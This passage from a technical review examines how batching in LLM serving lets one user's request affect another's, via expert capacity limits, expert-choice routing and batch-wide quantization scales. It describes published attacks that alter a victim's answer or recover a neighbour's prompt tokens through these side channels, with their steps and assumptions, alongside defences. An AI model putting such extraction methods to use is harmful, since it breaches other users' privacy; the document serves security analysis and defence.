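A capacity factor of at least $n/k$ closes the channel, because no expert can then run out of room. But it wastes space if the software reserves that space in advance. In the eight-prompt test, each expert would need 96 rows for an average of 24 tokens, so three quarters of the rows would stay empty.

Another way to close this channel is to keep customers apart. *GShard* divides a batch of $N$ tokens into $G$ groups for parallel processing and gives each group $2N/(GE)$ places in each of the $E$ experts. This is the formula above with $k = 2$ and $C = 1$, applied to one group. Tokens compete only within their group, so if an operator filled each group with a single customer's requests, customers could not crowd each other out. However, the groups would be small, so one customer's requests could more easily crowd each other out.

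### Which models drop tokens today

*Switch Transformers* followed *GShard* in passing overflowed tokens along the residual connection. It also describes an alternative, "No-Token-Left-Behind", which repeatedly reroutes overflowed tokens to experts that still have room, so that almost none go unprocessed. This would not restore non-interference, since other users' tokens could still cause a token to go to a lower-ranked expert. The paper raises a different problem, which is that a network may learn to associate certain tokens with certain experts and perform worse when rerouting changes the pairing.

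Later developers removed the limit. *Slicing and Dicing* credits Gale and colleagues (2022) with a dropless method that uses block-sparse computation to let experts process different numbers of tokens without a fixed capacity. Each token then always gets the experts the router selected for it.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, made the same change between V2 and V3. According to He and colleagues, DeepSeek-V2 used token dropping to relieve overloaded experts, mainly as a training technique. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that V3 drops no tokens in training or at inference. To keep the load even, the developers added a bias to each expert's score when selecting the top $k$. After every training step, they lowered the bias for overloaded experts and raised it for underloaded ones. The bias affects only which experts are selected, and the weight on each expert's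 output still comes from the original score.

This balancing uses the whole batch during training, but the report describes no such adjustment while the model serves users. A fixed bias is a constant like any other weight, but if an operator kept updating it on live traffic, it would become part of the residue $s$. DeepSeek evens out the load at inference by keeping extra copies of busy experts on other devices, as He and colleagues describe. The copies change where a token's computation takes place, but not the function the model computes.

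*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps the bias method and a small penalty for imbalance within single sequences. In the first few layers, it replaces the learned router with a fixed rule that maps each token's ID number to its experts, so neither the surrounding text nor the neighbours can affect the selection there.

He et al. observe that existing MoE models often run without dropping tokens at inference. The attack on "1+1=" would fail against such a deployment. But the serving software controls dropping, so a host can add it to a released model. He et al. added capacity limits to several, including Mixtral and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Readers therefore cannot tell from a developer's report whether another company hosting the same weights drops tokens.

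### Capacity limits added at serving time

He et al. (ICLR 2026) limit each expert to $\gamma$ times the average load, where $\gamma$ plays the same role as $C$, and apply the limit separately to the tokens on each device. When an expert receives too many tokens, the software drops some of them. The researchers compared dropping the latest tokens, the earliest tokens, random tokens, and those with the lowest router scores. The table gives OLMoE's average accuracy on eight benchmarks, which was 64.0% without any limit.

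| Capacity factor $\gamma$ | Drop latest | Drop earliest | Drop at random | Drop lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 60.8% | 60.8% | 61.3% | 64.0% |
| 1.5 | 55.1% | 56.0% | 59.1% | 63.1% |
| 1.0 | 51.8% | 52.0% | 53.1% | 61.1% |

Dropping tokens by score reduces accuracy far less, and He and colleagues call it stable because shuffling the sequences in a batch does not change which tokens survive. They cite Hayes and colleagues on the instability of order-based rules. But a rule can be stable under shuffling and still let one user's tokens displace another's. Suppose an expert has two places and the victim's token scores 0.6. It keeps its place if two neighbouring tokens score 0.5 and 0.4, but loses it if they score 0.9 and 0.8. Being first in the batch would protect the token under an order-based rule, but it doesn't when tokens are dropped by score.

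On the instruction-tuned version of Mixtral, with a capacity factor of $\gamma = 1.5$, this method made inference 1.87 times as fast, while average accuracy on nine benchmarks fell only from 74.3% to 73.8%. Hayes and colleagues changed the answer to "1+1=" at a similar capacity factor. The two results are compatible because the benchmarks measure the average effect of ordinary neighbours, whereas Hayes and colleagues searched for neighbours that would harm one prompt.

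A second version of the method, Expanded Drop, also lets tokens use spare places at other experts on the same device. A token may get fewer than $k$ experts if neighbouring tokens are routed to the same ones, or more than $k$ if nearby experts are idle. Expanded Drop recovered most of the lost accuracy. OLMoE's instruction-tuned version scored 63.5% without a limit, 62.3% with simple dropping and 63.2% with Expanded Drop. Mixtral scored 74.5% with Expanded Drop, slightly above its score without a limit.

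He and colleagues also tried setting one limit per device instead of one per expert. On a Qwen3 MoE model, Expanded Drop with this limit and $\gamma = 1$ scored 74.8%, compared with 75.6% for the unmodified model, and ran 1.31 times as fast. Under a shared limit, tokens that need different experts can crowd each other out if those experts are on the same device.

### Borrowing experts that neighbours have loaded

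Capacity limits help when experts have too many tokens, but during decoding experts usually have too few, because each request in the batch adds only one token per step. Most of the time therefore goes into fetching experts' weights from the accelerator's main memory, which takes almost as long for one token as for several.

A batch therefore takes more resources to process when it needs more different experts. If routers selected eight of 128 experts uniformly at random for each token, a batch of 16 tokens would need about 82 different experts ($128\,(1-(1-8/128)^{16})$). *XShare* (2026), which treats expert selection as a problem for the whole batch, reports that batches of 32 needed 62% of all experts and batches of 64 needed 95%.

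*Opportunistic Expert Activation* (Oncescu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reduces this number by letting tokens share experts. Each token keeps its $k_0$ highest-ranked experts, where $k_0$ is smaller than the usual $k$. The software loads all of these experts, then fills each token's remaining places, up to $k$, with the experts that the router ranks highest for that token among those already loaded.

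Suppose $k = 3$ and $k_0 = 1$, and a token's router ranks experts 4, 9, 2 and 7 highest, in that order. If the neighbours' top experts are 9 and 2, the token uses experts 4, 9 and 2, just as it would in the original model. If the only other loaded expert is 7, it uses experts 4 and 7. If the token is alone in its batch, it uses only expert 4.

In this method, a request's experts depend on the highest-ranked experts of every other request in the batch. Oncescu and colleagues point out that each token's first $k_0$ experts form a baseline that does not depend on the batch. This holds within one layer for a given input, but the method rescales the weights over the final set of experts, so another request can change how much the baseline experts contribute. The altered output then goes into the next layer's router, which may select a different baseline.

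The tests used two Qwen3 models with batches of at most 16 requests. The table compares accuracy for $k_0 = 3$ with accuracy for the original eight experts and for a version that uses only each token's own top three.

| Model and method | AIME24 (mathematics) | GPQA (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | MATH-500 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, original | 80.4% | 60.2% | 62.1% | 92.8% |
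| Qwen3-30B, borrowing | 80.0% | 58.6% | 61.2% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, own top three only | 51.2% | 45.7% | 37.4% | 91.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, original | 85.0% | 68.4% | 68.5% | 94.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, borrowing | 81.4% | 66.3% | 63.4% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-235B, own top three only | 17.5% | 43.8% | 5.7% | 80.9% |

For the smaller model, borrowing at this setting cut the time spent in MoE layers by 39% with little loss of accuracy. For the larger one, Oncescu and colleagues recommend $k_0 = 5$, which saved 15%. At that setting, accuracy was 66.1% on the programming test and within 1.4 points of the original on the other three.

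The rows without borrowing also show how much the other requests in a batch contribute, because a request alone in its batch has none to borrow from and decodes exactly as in those rows. On the programming test, the larger model would score 5.7% if it decoded each request alone, compared with 63.4% when it decodes them alongside others. It would clearly fail the deletion test from the first section, which removes everyone else's requests and compares the answers.

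The kind of neighbour matters too. Oncescu and colleagues explain that similar tokens tend to need the same experts, which leaves fewer extra ones to borrow. They regard their accuracy figures as conservative because their benchmark batches contained similar tasks. Padding can also change which experts are active. In their tests, batches of seven activated more experts than batches of eight because SGLang had added a dummy token to reach a standard size, and the dummy activated experts that no real token needed. They avoided this by preparing the engine for every batch size up to 16. Otherwise, real tokens could also have borrowed the dummy's experts.

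### One expert budget for the whole batch

Abbasi, Shi and Kolouri (2026), in *BASE*, published in September 2026, go further by fixing the number of experts, $M$, that the whole batch may load in each layer. Their method estimates how much the layer's output would change if it left out a given expert $u$. It adds up these estimates across the batch:

$$\hat D_u = \sum_{t} w_{t,u}^2\,\hat e_u(z_t).$$

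The sum covers the tokens $t$ for which the router selected expert $u$. Here $w_{t,u}$ is the router's weight, $z_t$ is the token's vector, and $\hat e_u(z_t)$ is the predicted squared length of the expert's output. A small linear model makes this prediction, because computing the real output would require loading the expert first. The software loads the $M$ experts with the largest totals, and each token uses its highest-ranked experts among those loaded.

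One request's experts therefore depend on the router weights and token vectors of all the others. Unlike the borrowing method, this method does not guarantee a token even its top expert. Abbasi and colleagues construct an example with five tokens and a budget of three experts. The software leaves out two experts that are each some token's first choice, and loads another that is no token's first choice but has a larger total.

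They compared their method with four others that also select experts for a whole batch. SERE, like the borrowing method, starts from each token's top experts, but it replaces missing experts with similar ones that are already loaded. Lynx uses router confidence and each expert's popularity in the batch. ExFold sets a fixed budget and estimates the size of each expert's output from calibration data. The table gives Qwen3-30B's average score on eight benchmarks, with 16 requests per batch. Within each column, Abbasi and colleagues chose settings that gave similar speeds.

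| Method | Tight expert budget | Looser expert budget |
|---|---|---|
| SERE | 37.5% | 70.2% |
| Opportunistic expert activation | 43.0% | 70.2% |
| ExFold | 44.4% | 79.8% |
| Lynx | 46.9% | 81.7% |
| BASE | 76.4% | 82.5% |

The unmodified model also scored 82.5%. BASE generated tokens 60% faster than the unmodified model with the looser budget of 16 experts, and 73% faster with the tight budget of ten. The low scores for opportunistic expert activation do not contradict the earlier results, because Abbasi and colleagues set $k_0$ to 1 and 2, below the range Oncescu and colleagues had tested. The benchmarks and model version also differed.

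Losses on particular tasks can be much larger than the average loss. With ten experts, BASE scored 89.8% on a set of yes-or-no questions, the same as the original model to one decimal place. But its score on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, fell from 78.8% to 59.8%. Abbasi and colleagues also tested batches of 8 to 128 and found that SERE and opportunistic expert activation lost more accuracy as batches got smaller, while BASE stayed fairly stable. Under the first two methods, a user could therefore get worse answers when the service is quiet than when it is busy.

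Accuracy is also an indirect measure of influence. If a change of neighbours corrects ten answers and makes ten others wrong, the score stays the same even though twenty answers changed. Measuring influence directly would require repeating the same requests with different neighbours and comparing each answer. The accuracy figures for these methods don't show whether an attacker could steer a chosen victim's answer, but all the methods let the content of one request affect which experts process another.

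### Experts left in memory by earlier requests

A related method makes routing depend on earlier tokens. Some machines cannot fit all the experts in GPU memory, so they keep a few there and copy in others when needed. *Prefetch-Steered Routing* (2026) describes an earlier technique, Cache-Prior routing, which adds a bonus to the scores of experts already in GPU memory before selecting the top $k$. Those experts may be there because earlier tokens needed them, so if the machine keeps them between requests, one user's text can affect which experts the next user gets, even when requests run one at a time. That influence passes through the residue $s$, and clearing or resetting the expert cache between users would remove it.

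### The price of independent routing

To close the channel through expert selection, an operator can let each token's router choose from all the experts and never drop or replace its choices. Other tokens in the batch may still change how kernels round an expert's sums, which is a separate problem. If speed matters, the operator can also reduce $k$ to $k_0$ for every token, without letting tokens borrow each other's experts. This loads the same experts as the method of Oncescu and colleagues does for the same $k_0$, so by their latency model it should save about as much time.

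The loss of accuracy depends on the model. When each token used only its own top five experts, Qwen3-30B scored 56.2% on the science questions, compared with 60.2% for the original, and showed no statistically significant loss on the other three tests. Qwen3-235B fell from 68.4% to 60.6% on science and from 68.5% to 53.5% on programming. Borrowing at the same setting raised those scores to 67.5% and 66.1%, but made each user's answer depend on the rest of the batch.

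## Expert-choice routing: recovering a neighbour's prompt and seeing later tokens

In the routing described so far, known as token choice, the router picks experts for each token. With a capacity limit, one user's tokens affect another's only when an expert runs out of room. *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing* (Zhou, Lei and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that picks tokens for each expert instead. It ranks all the tokens in a batch by their scores for each expert and gives that expert a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones, so tokens compete for places in every batch.

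Every expert then has exactly the same load, and a token can go to several experts or none. In one model, most tokens went to one or two experts, 23% went to three or four, and about 3% went to more than four. The method also reached the same quality as *GShard*'s two-expert routing in less than half the training steps.

### A ranking that covers the whole batch

The number of tokens each expert takes is

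$$K = \frac{B\,L\,\gamma}{N},$$

where $B$ is the number of requests in the batch, $L$ is the length of the longest one, $N$ is the number of experts, and $\gamma$ is the average number of experts per token. Leaving ties aside, an expert processes a token if fewer than $K$ tokens in the batch have a higher score for that expert. The rule compares the token's score with everyone else's, so any other token can affect the result by moving above or below it in the ranking.

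Suppose requests A and B have two tokens each, there are two experts, and $\gamma = 1$, so $K = 2$. A's tokens score 0.9 and 0.6 for expert 1, and B's first token scores 0.3. Each token's scores for the two experts add to 1.

| Score of B's second token for expert 1 | Expert 1 processes | Expert 2 processes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | both of A's tokens | both of B's tokens |
| 0.8 | A's first and B's second | A's second and B's first |

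B changed one token, which moved A's second token to a different expert. B could also affect A by sending a longer request, because that increases $L$ and therefore $K$. With 32 requests, eight experts and $\gamma = 1$, lengthening the longest request from 20 tokens to 60 raises $K$ from 80 to 240.

A generous capacity factor closes the channel under token choice, but this fix is impractical under expert choice. Every token is guaranteed to be selected only if $K$ is at least $BL$, which requires $\gamma \ge N$. Every expert would then process every token, eliminating the computational savings that are the reason for using experts.

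Papers differ on whether expert-choice routing drops tokens. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) states that it drops none, since no expert receives more tokens than it can take. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* counts a token as dropped if no expert selects it. The second definition is more useful here because such a token misses the layer's expert computation, just as an overflowed token does.

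### How a tie reveals a hidden token

Hayes and colleagues had used expert capacity to change a victim's answer. In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, Yona, Shumailov, Hayes and Carlini, all of Google DeepMind, used expert-choice routing to read a victim's prompt.

The attack works by making a hidden token in the victim's prompt compete with the attacker's guess at it for an expert's last place. The attacker either already knows the text before the hidden token or starts at the beginning of the prompt, and puts the same text before the guess. Up to the first MoE layer, a token's vector depends only on that token and the text before it, so a correct guess has the same vector and router score as the hidden token.

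The token with the higher score gets the place regardless of the order of the requests. If the scores are equal, the token that comes first in the batch gets it. The table shows the six cases that Yona and colleagues list.

| Guess's score compared with the hidden token's | First in the batch | Does the expert process the guess? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | guess | yes |
| Higher | hidden token | yes |
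| Lower | guess | no |
| Lower | hidden token | no |
| Equal | guess | yes |
| Equal | hidden token | no |

The paper's table labels the last column "Target token", but the outcomes fit the guess, which is also the token the algorithm checks. With only one place left, the hidden token always has the opposite outcome to the guess.

Order matters only in the last two rows, so an attacker who can run the same batch twice, swapping the order of the two requests, can tell a correct guess from a wrong one. The attacker doesn't need to see the victim's output, because losing the place changes the attacker's own. Other things, such as rounding or the unknown rest of the victim's prompt, can also change the attacker's output, so Yona and colleagues used a local copy of the model to work out which experts had processed the guess.

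An attacker who has a guess at the whole prompt can check it with two queries, because the last token's vector depends on all the text before it. Without a guess, the attacker has to recover the prompt one token at a time.

The formula for expert choice doesn't specify which of two tied tokens an expert selects. That depends on the sorting routine in the software library, in this case PyTorch. On a GPU, the version that Yona and colleagues used kept tied items in batch order when it sorted more than 32 of them. On a CPU the order was inconsistent, so the attack would have needed another way to exploit ties. The attack could therefore work on one service and fail on another that implements the same published formula.

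### What the attack recovered, and under what conditions

Yona and colleagues tested the attack on the first two blocks of Mixtral-8x7B, in batches of 32 sequences. Mixtral uses token choice, so they replaced its router with an expert-choice one. They also rounded the router weights to five digits to induce ties. The secret messages were the 1,000 most common English words, spelled one character per token. The attacker guessed each token from the 26 lowercase letters and the space.

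The attack recovered 996 of the 1,000 words in full, and 4,833 of the 4,838 tokens. It needed an average of about 100 queries to the target model per token. Yona and colleagues had to try all eight experts in the first layer to get recovery above 99%.

They made three assumptions about the attacker:

- The attacker has the model's weights.
- The attacker controls where their own inputs and the victim's go in the batch.
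- The attacker can submit queries repeatedly, and the victim's prompt is in the same batch every time.

The second and third assumptions would be hard to meet on a busy service with continuous batching, where the scheduler decides which requests share a batch and the victim normally sends a prompt only once. Yona and colleagues call the assumed capabilities unrealistic and say the attack is not currently feasible against real systems.

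The attack would also need far more queries and computation in a realistic setting. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a prompt of $M$ tokens, the paper gives the number of queries to the target as $O(VM^2)$. Mixtral's full vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so if the number of queries grows in proportion to $V$, about 100 queries per token would become roughly 120,000. Computation on the local copy grows even faster, because a token can take up to $2^{DN}$ paths through $D$ layers of $N$ experts. That is 65,536 paths for two layers of eight experts and about $10^{24}$ for ten layers.

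Yona and colleagues expect that the attack can be improved. A language model could propose likely next tokens, so the attacker would not have to try them all in order, and targeting the last MoE layer might remove the need to trace paths. They also believe the attack could work without the model's weights, though less efficiently. They tested none of these ideas.

The experiment is convincing evidence that the channel can carry a neighbour's exact text, because the attacker recovered almost all of it using only their own output. It provides little evidence about the risk to existing services, because the researchers had to install the vulnerable router themselves.

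Their main recommendation for defence is to keep different users' data in a batch independent. An operator could do this by ranking each user's tokens separately. They also suggest adding randomness to the batch order, the capacity factor, the input or the routing. As with capacity limits, randomness would make the attack less reliable without closing the channel.

### Later tokens that decide what happens to earlier ones

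Ranking each request separately protects users from each other, but tokens within a request still compete. Suppose the four tokens in the earlier example form a single sequence, with A's two first and B's two after them. When the fourth token's score for expert 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the second token moves from expert 1 to expert 2. A later token has changed what the model computes at an earlier position. The causal mask was supposed to prevent this, and it still does inside attention, but the ranking also lets later tokens affect earlier ones.

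This causes different problems in training and in use. During training, the model receives a whole text and has to predict each token from those before it. If the routing at one position depends on the next token, the model can learn to infer that token from the routing. When the model generates text, the next token doesn't exist yet, so the software cannot compute the same ranking. Zhou and colleagues noted in their 2022 paper that the method might not immediately apply to text generation because the selection uses both past and future tokens.

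Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, calculated how much information the routing could carry. In a sequence of $T$ tokens, each expert selects $\gamma T/N$ of them. Counting the possible selections for all $N$ experts and dividing by the number of tokens gives, in bits per token,

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\log_2 \binom{T}{\gamma T/N}^{N} > \gamma \log_2\frac{1-R}{R}, \qquad R = \frac{\gamma}{N}.$$

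For 16 experts and an average of two per token, $R = 0.125$ and the bound is about 5.6 bits per layer. Nine such layers could carry more than 50 bits per token, while identifying one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits. A trained network may use much less than the 50-bit capacity.

To test whether networks use information leaked from later tokens, Wang and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and varied the size of the chunk within which experts chose. A chunk of 8,192 tokens covered four training sequences, 2,048 covered one, and 512 covered a quarter of one. With the smallest chunks, the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, was about 10% lower than expected. This apparent improvement shrank when the researchers shuffled tokens across chunks before the selection, so that neighbours in the text no longer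 competed directly.

As with MoCo's shuffled batch normalization, the shuffling changes only which items share a computation, so the result is good evidence of leakage in chunks of 512 tokens. Larger chunks produced no such drop, which suggests that the networks used the channel much less at those sizes, although a small leak might not show in the loss. Wang and colleagues still call the problem "fatal" because it undermines both the model's ability to generalize and the measurement of its performance.

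### Which tokens should compete

Whether expert choice violates either of the two standard no-influence claims depends on which tokens the software ranks together.

| Tokens ranked together | Can another request affect a token's experts? | Can later text in the same request affect them? |
|---|---|---|
| The whole batch | yes | yes |
| One request | no | yes |
| The current token of each request | yes | no |
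| None (each token faces a fixed threshold) | no | no |

Zhou and colleagues proposed a solution close to the third row, which was to collect a large batch, send the tokens of each sequence to different groups, and let experts choose within each group. Tokens from the same sequence would then no longer compete directly. A later token could still affect an earlier one indirectly, by displacing a token from another sequence, whose altered vector might then affect the earlier token in a higher layer. Grouping tokens by position would prevent this, because no token in a group could come from further along in the text than another.

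This solution protects earlier tokens from later ones by making different users' tokens compete. It also works badly when few requests are running, because each expert then has few tokens to choose from. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) list several methods that select among the current tokens of different sequences in *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling*. They warn that such routing can be sensitive to batch composition and raises privacy concerns when several customers share a system.

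### Predicting the outcome of the ranking

Another approach keeps the ranking during training and replaces it with a prediction when the model generates text. *Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) does this in a transformer where some tokens skip entire blocks. A router scores every token in a sequence, and only the highest-scoring ones go through the block's attention and feed-forward network. The rest pass unchanged through the residual connection. In the best configuration, every second block processed only 256 of 2,048 tokens.

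The ranking covers one sequence at a time, so it creates no channel between users. But a later token can displace an earlier one from the block. This has wider effects than in an ordinary MoE layer, because a token that skips the block also skips its attention, so later tokens cannot attend to it there.

Raposo and colleagues tested two ways to make the routing decision without using later tokens. The first adds a term to the training loss that pushes the router's output above 0.5 for tokens in the top group and below 0.5 for the others. This worsened the main training objective by about 0.2% to 0.3%. The second trains a small separate network to predict from a token's own vector whether it will be in the top group, without affecting the main objective.

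The predictor reached at least 97% accuracy early in training. On 256,000 held-out sequences, switching from the ranking to the predictor caused little loss of performance. With the predictor, the causal claim holds during generation, but the ranking still uses later tokens during training.

### Replacing the ranking with a fixed threshold

Wang and colleagues used token choice instead of expert choice, and balanced the load with the per-expert biases that DeepSeek-V3 later used. They updated the biases only from earlier batches, because using the current sequence's load would leak information about future tokens. On the validation set, the busiest expert in their one-billion-parameter model received 4% more tokens than average, compared with 72% more under the conventional method, which adds a penalty for imbalance to the training loss. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell slightly,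 from 9.56 to 9.50.

Sun and colleagues took an approach between the two. Under expert choice, the score of the $K$-th token in the ranking acts as a threshold that changes with every batch. They keep a running average of it for each expert $i$:

$$c_i \leftarrow \beta c_i + (1-\beta)\, r_i^{(K)}.$$

Here $r_i^{(K)}$ is the $K$-th highest score for that expert in the current batch, and $\beta$ is 0.999. A token uses the expert if its score exceeds $c_i$, so the number of tokens per expert varies from batch to batch. Unlike batch normalization, the method uses its running average during training as well. The exception is the first 4,000 steps, when the software uses ordinary expert choice because the average is still unreliable.

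The comparison of the methods used a model with 575 million parameters. In the ordinary expert-choice version, experts ranked tokens during training and used fixed thresholds for the test. The benchmark score is an average over a standard set of tasks.

| Method | Validation loss | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Token choice with Wang and colleagues' biases | 2.898 | 18.0 |
| Expert choice, ranking 512,000 tokens together | 2.843 | 19.9 |
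| Threshold routing | 2.844 | 19.9 |

These results weaken the case for calling the leak fatal. A model trained with expert choice still performed well after the researchers removed its access to later tokens, provided the ranking had covered enough of them. The next table shows the results for smaller rankings.

| Tokens ranked together in training | Training loss | Validation loss with fixed thresholds |
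|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2.874 | 2.910 |
| 8,000 | 2.844 | 2.845 |
| 64,000 | 2.836 | 2.841 |
| 512,000 | 2.840 | 2.843 |

The gap of 0.036 in the first row might come from leaked information the model could no longer use. Sun and colleagues instead attribute it to the noisy threshold produced by ranking few tokens. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. In larger rankings, any single token has little effect on the threshold, which reduces both leakage and noise. The evidence also comes from one team and small models, the largest with 2.4 billion parameters.

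Fixed thresholds close both channels in a service as long as nobody updates them on live traffic. However, Sun and colleagues set a capacity limit during training to keep the GPUs from running out of memory. If an engine kept such a limit when serving users, one customer's tokens could again crowd out another's.

### Where expert choice is in use

Developers of left-to-right language models have mostly stayed with token choice. According to *Slicing and Dicing*, this is partly because expert choice leaks information about future tokens and gives some tokens more experts than others.

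Expert choice is better suited to the parts of a model that may read the whole text at once. *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a version of T5 that uses expert choice in the encoder, which reads the input, and token choice in the decoder, which writes the output. An encoder has no causal mask, so later tokens are already allowed to affect earlier ones.

Diffusion language models fill in many positions of a text over repeated passes instead of writing from left to right. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* argues for using expert-choice routing in these models because it balances the load across experts by construction and lets developers vary the amount of computation. Since these models don't generate text in left-to-right order, it isn't a problem if later tokens affect routing. But if a service ranks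 tokens from several requests together, one user's text can still change which experts process another's.

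## Quantization scales shared by a batch, and a check on the computation graph

The routing channels affect only models that contain experts, but another channel can appear in almost any network that runs at low precision. Operators often quantize a model to save memory and time, which means replacing each number with the nearest of a small set of levels (at most 256 in an 8-bit format). If the software bases the spacing of those levels on the whole batch, one request's numbers affect the rounding of another's.

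Weights don't depend on the input, so an operator can quantize them before the service starts. Activations, the numbers each layer computes from the input, vary from request to request. Static quantization uses sample data to set the spacing between their rounded values in advance. Dynamic quantization computes this spacing during each pass from the activations present, which usually gives better accuracy.

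### How a neighbour coarsens the rounding

In a common signed 8-bit scheme, the software finds the largest absolute value in an array and divides it by 127 to get a scale $s$. It stores each number $x$ as an integer $q$, and later operations use $\hat{x}$:

$$s = \frac{\max |x|}{127}, \qquad q = \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{x}{s}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = s\,q.$$

Suppose request A's row is (0.34, 1.27) and no other value in the batch is larger than 1.27. The scale is 0.01, so 0.34 becomes the integer 34 and later operations still use 0.34. If a neighbour's row contains 12.7, the scale rises to 0.1. Dividing 0.34 by the new scale gives 3.4, which rounds to 3, so later operations use 0.3. The largest possible rounding error grows from 0.005 to 0.05.

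As with the shared division in the first section, the neighbour has no effect while its values stay between −1.27 and 1.27.

Rounding works differently in 8-bit floating-point (FP8) formats because their levels are closer together near zero. The largest value in the E4M3 format is 448, so the software can use $\max|x|/448$ as the scale. A's 0.34 becomes about 0.340 if the largest value in the batch is 1.27, 0.321 if it is 9, and 0.340 again if it is 12.7. The neighbour still affects the result, but a larger neighbour doesn't always make the rounding worse.

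### One scale per tensor, per token or per channel

A tensor is an array of numbers, here with one row per token and one column per feature, or channel. In this example, B's row is (12.7, 0.5). The table shows A's row after signed 8-bit rounding, with and without B in the batch.

| How the software sets the activation scale | A alone | A with B |
|---|---|---|
| One scale for the whole tensor | (0.34, 1.27) | (0.30, 1.30) |
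| One scale per token | (0.34, 1.27) | (0.34, 1.27) |
| One scale per channel | (0.34, 1.27) | (0.30, 1.27) |
| A fixed scale of 0.05 | (0.35, 1.25) | (0.35, 1.25) |

Per-token scales remove the hidden channel because each scale is computed from a single row. Per-channel scales for activations leave it in place, since each is computed from a column that contains values from every request. Engineers more often use per-channel scales for weights, where they are harmless because no request changes the weights. vLLM's *PTPC-FP8* describes combining per-token scales for activations with per-channel scales for weights, and reports accuracy close to that of a 16-bit model.

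A fixed scale also removes the channel, but it can't adapt to unusual inputs. With a scale of 0.05, the largest value the format can represent is 6.35, so B's 12.7 would become 6.35. In the PyTorch forum discussion *Dynamic Quantization produces inconsistent outputs*, one commenter recommends static quantization as a partial remedy but warns that it doesn't handle changing distributions.

With one scale for the whole tensor, the claim that later text cannot affect earlier positions can also be false. The model processes many of a prompt's tokens together, so a large activation at a later token can change the rounding at an earlier one, even if the request is alone in its batch. Per-token scales prevent this too.

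Using a separate scale for each row may even save time. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Leak Your Data Across the Batch*, explain that finding one maximum for a whole tensor forces different parts of a GPU to synchronize, whereas those parts can find each row's maximum independently. This remedy may therefore involve no loss of speed or accuracy, unlike independent expert routing.

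### Default scales in current engines

Foerster and colleagues surveyed the main serving engines and libraries and found that most engines built for language models already use per-token scales for 8-bit integers. Whole-tensor scales remain in some FP8 modes and in general-purpose libraries such as PyTorch and ONNX Runtime.

They list vLLM's FP8 mode, which quantizes a model as it loads, as using one activation scale per tensor by default. vLLM's current documentation, *Online Quantization*, shows that this depends on the hardware. Under the setting `fp8_per_tensor`, linear layers use per-token activation scales on some GPUs, including NVIDIA's Ada and Hopper, because this is faster. In one version of the source code, vLLM uses per-token scales if the CUTLASS kernel library supports FP8 on the machine, and one scale per tensor otherwise. Two companies with different hardware could therefore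 start the same model with the same command and get different isolation between their users.

The documented exception covers only linear layers. The documentation still specifies one activation scale per tensor for expert layers in a mixture of experts under this setting.

The table combines vLLM's documentation with the survey by Foerster and colleagues.

| Software and setting | Activation scale | Can a neighbour change it? |
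|---|---|---|
| vLLM, `fp8_per_tensor`, linear layers on Ada or Hopper | one per token | no |
| vLLM, `fp8_per_tensor`, where per-token scaling is unavailable | one per tensor | yes |
| vLLM, `fp8_per_block` | one per 128 values within a token | no |
| vLLM, `mxfp8` | one per 32 values within a token | no |
| SGLang, default 8-bit integer modes | one per token | no |
| SGLang, `fp8dq-per_tensor` (optional) | one per tensor | yes |
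| ONNX Runtime, `quantize_dynamic()` | one per tensor | yes |
| PyTorch, default setting | one per tensor | yes |
| TensorRT-LLM, default 8-bit modes | fixed in advance | no |

Formats with fewer bits often use two levels of scales. In an example for its TensorRT library, NVIDIA computes a scale for each block of 16 values within a row and stores those scales in FP8. A second scale, which is constant in the example, is applied to the block scales. If an engine computed this second scale from the whole batch, one user's input could again affect another's output, even though every block lies within one user's row.

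### Recovering a neighbour's tokens from rounding errors

Foerster and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could use a shared scale to read someone else's text. The attack targets decoding in a batch with one request from the attacker and one from the victim, so each step processes exactly two tokens under shared scales. The victim's token affects the rounding of the attacker's activations, which slightly changes the probabilities the model computes for the attacker's next token.

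At each step, the attacker records the log probability of the most likely token for their own request, then repeats the step on a local copy of the model. The attacker tries candidates from the vocabulary in place of the victim's hidden token, starting with those to which the language model assigns the highest probability given the text recovered so far. The search stops when a candidate reproduces the recorded log probability to within one millionth.

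This attack requires less access to the victim than the expert-choice attack, which needed the victim's prompt in the batch for every query. The attacker shares a batch with the victim once and searches elsewhere. If the model's weights are not public, the attacker has to test candidates through the service, filling whole batches with their own requests.

The researchers used three small language models on Intel processors, with hidden sequences of up to 20 tokens. They ran each setting 100 times, with a limit of four hours per sequence.

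| Model | Source of hidden text | Runs finished | Tokens recovered correctly | Mean candidates tried per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | TinyStories | 100 | 100% | 424 |
| TinyStories-1M | WikiText | 12 | 99.6% | 8,095 |
| TinyStories-1M | AG News | 8 | 100% | 7,489 |
| Pythia-70M | WikiText | 96 | 99.6% | 1,343 |
| SmolLM2-135M | WikiText | 88 | 100% | 985 |

The accuracy figures cover only the runs that finished. For a model trained on children's stories and attacked on news text, 92 of 100 runs did not finish. In a real attack, the victim's text would be an answer written by the model itself, so the model's predictions should be a better guide to that text. Trying candidates in random order would take about 25,000 attempts per token.

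The team ran a similar test on image classifiers, with handwritten digits as the hidden inputs. When the attacker's candidates included the victim's exact image, the attack identified it in 58 of 60 trials. When they didn't, the attacker guessed which digit the image showed with 10% to 16% accuracy, where chance is 10%. The attacker could therefore use the channel to confirm a guess, but could learn little about an input that they could not list in advance.

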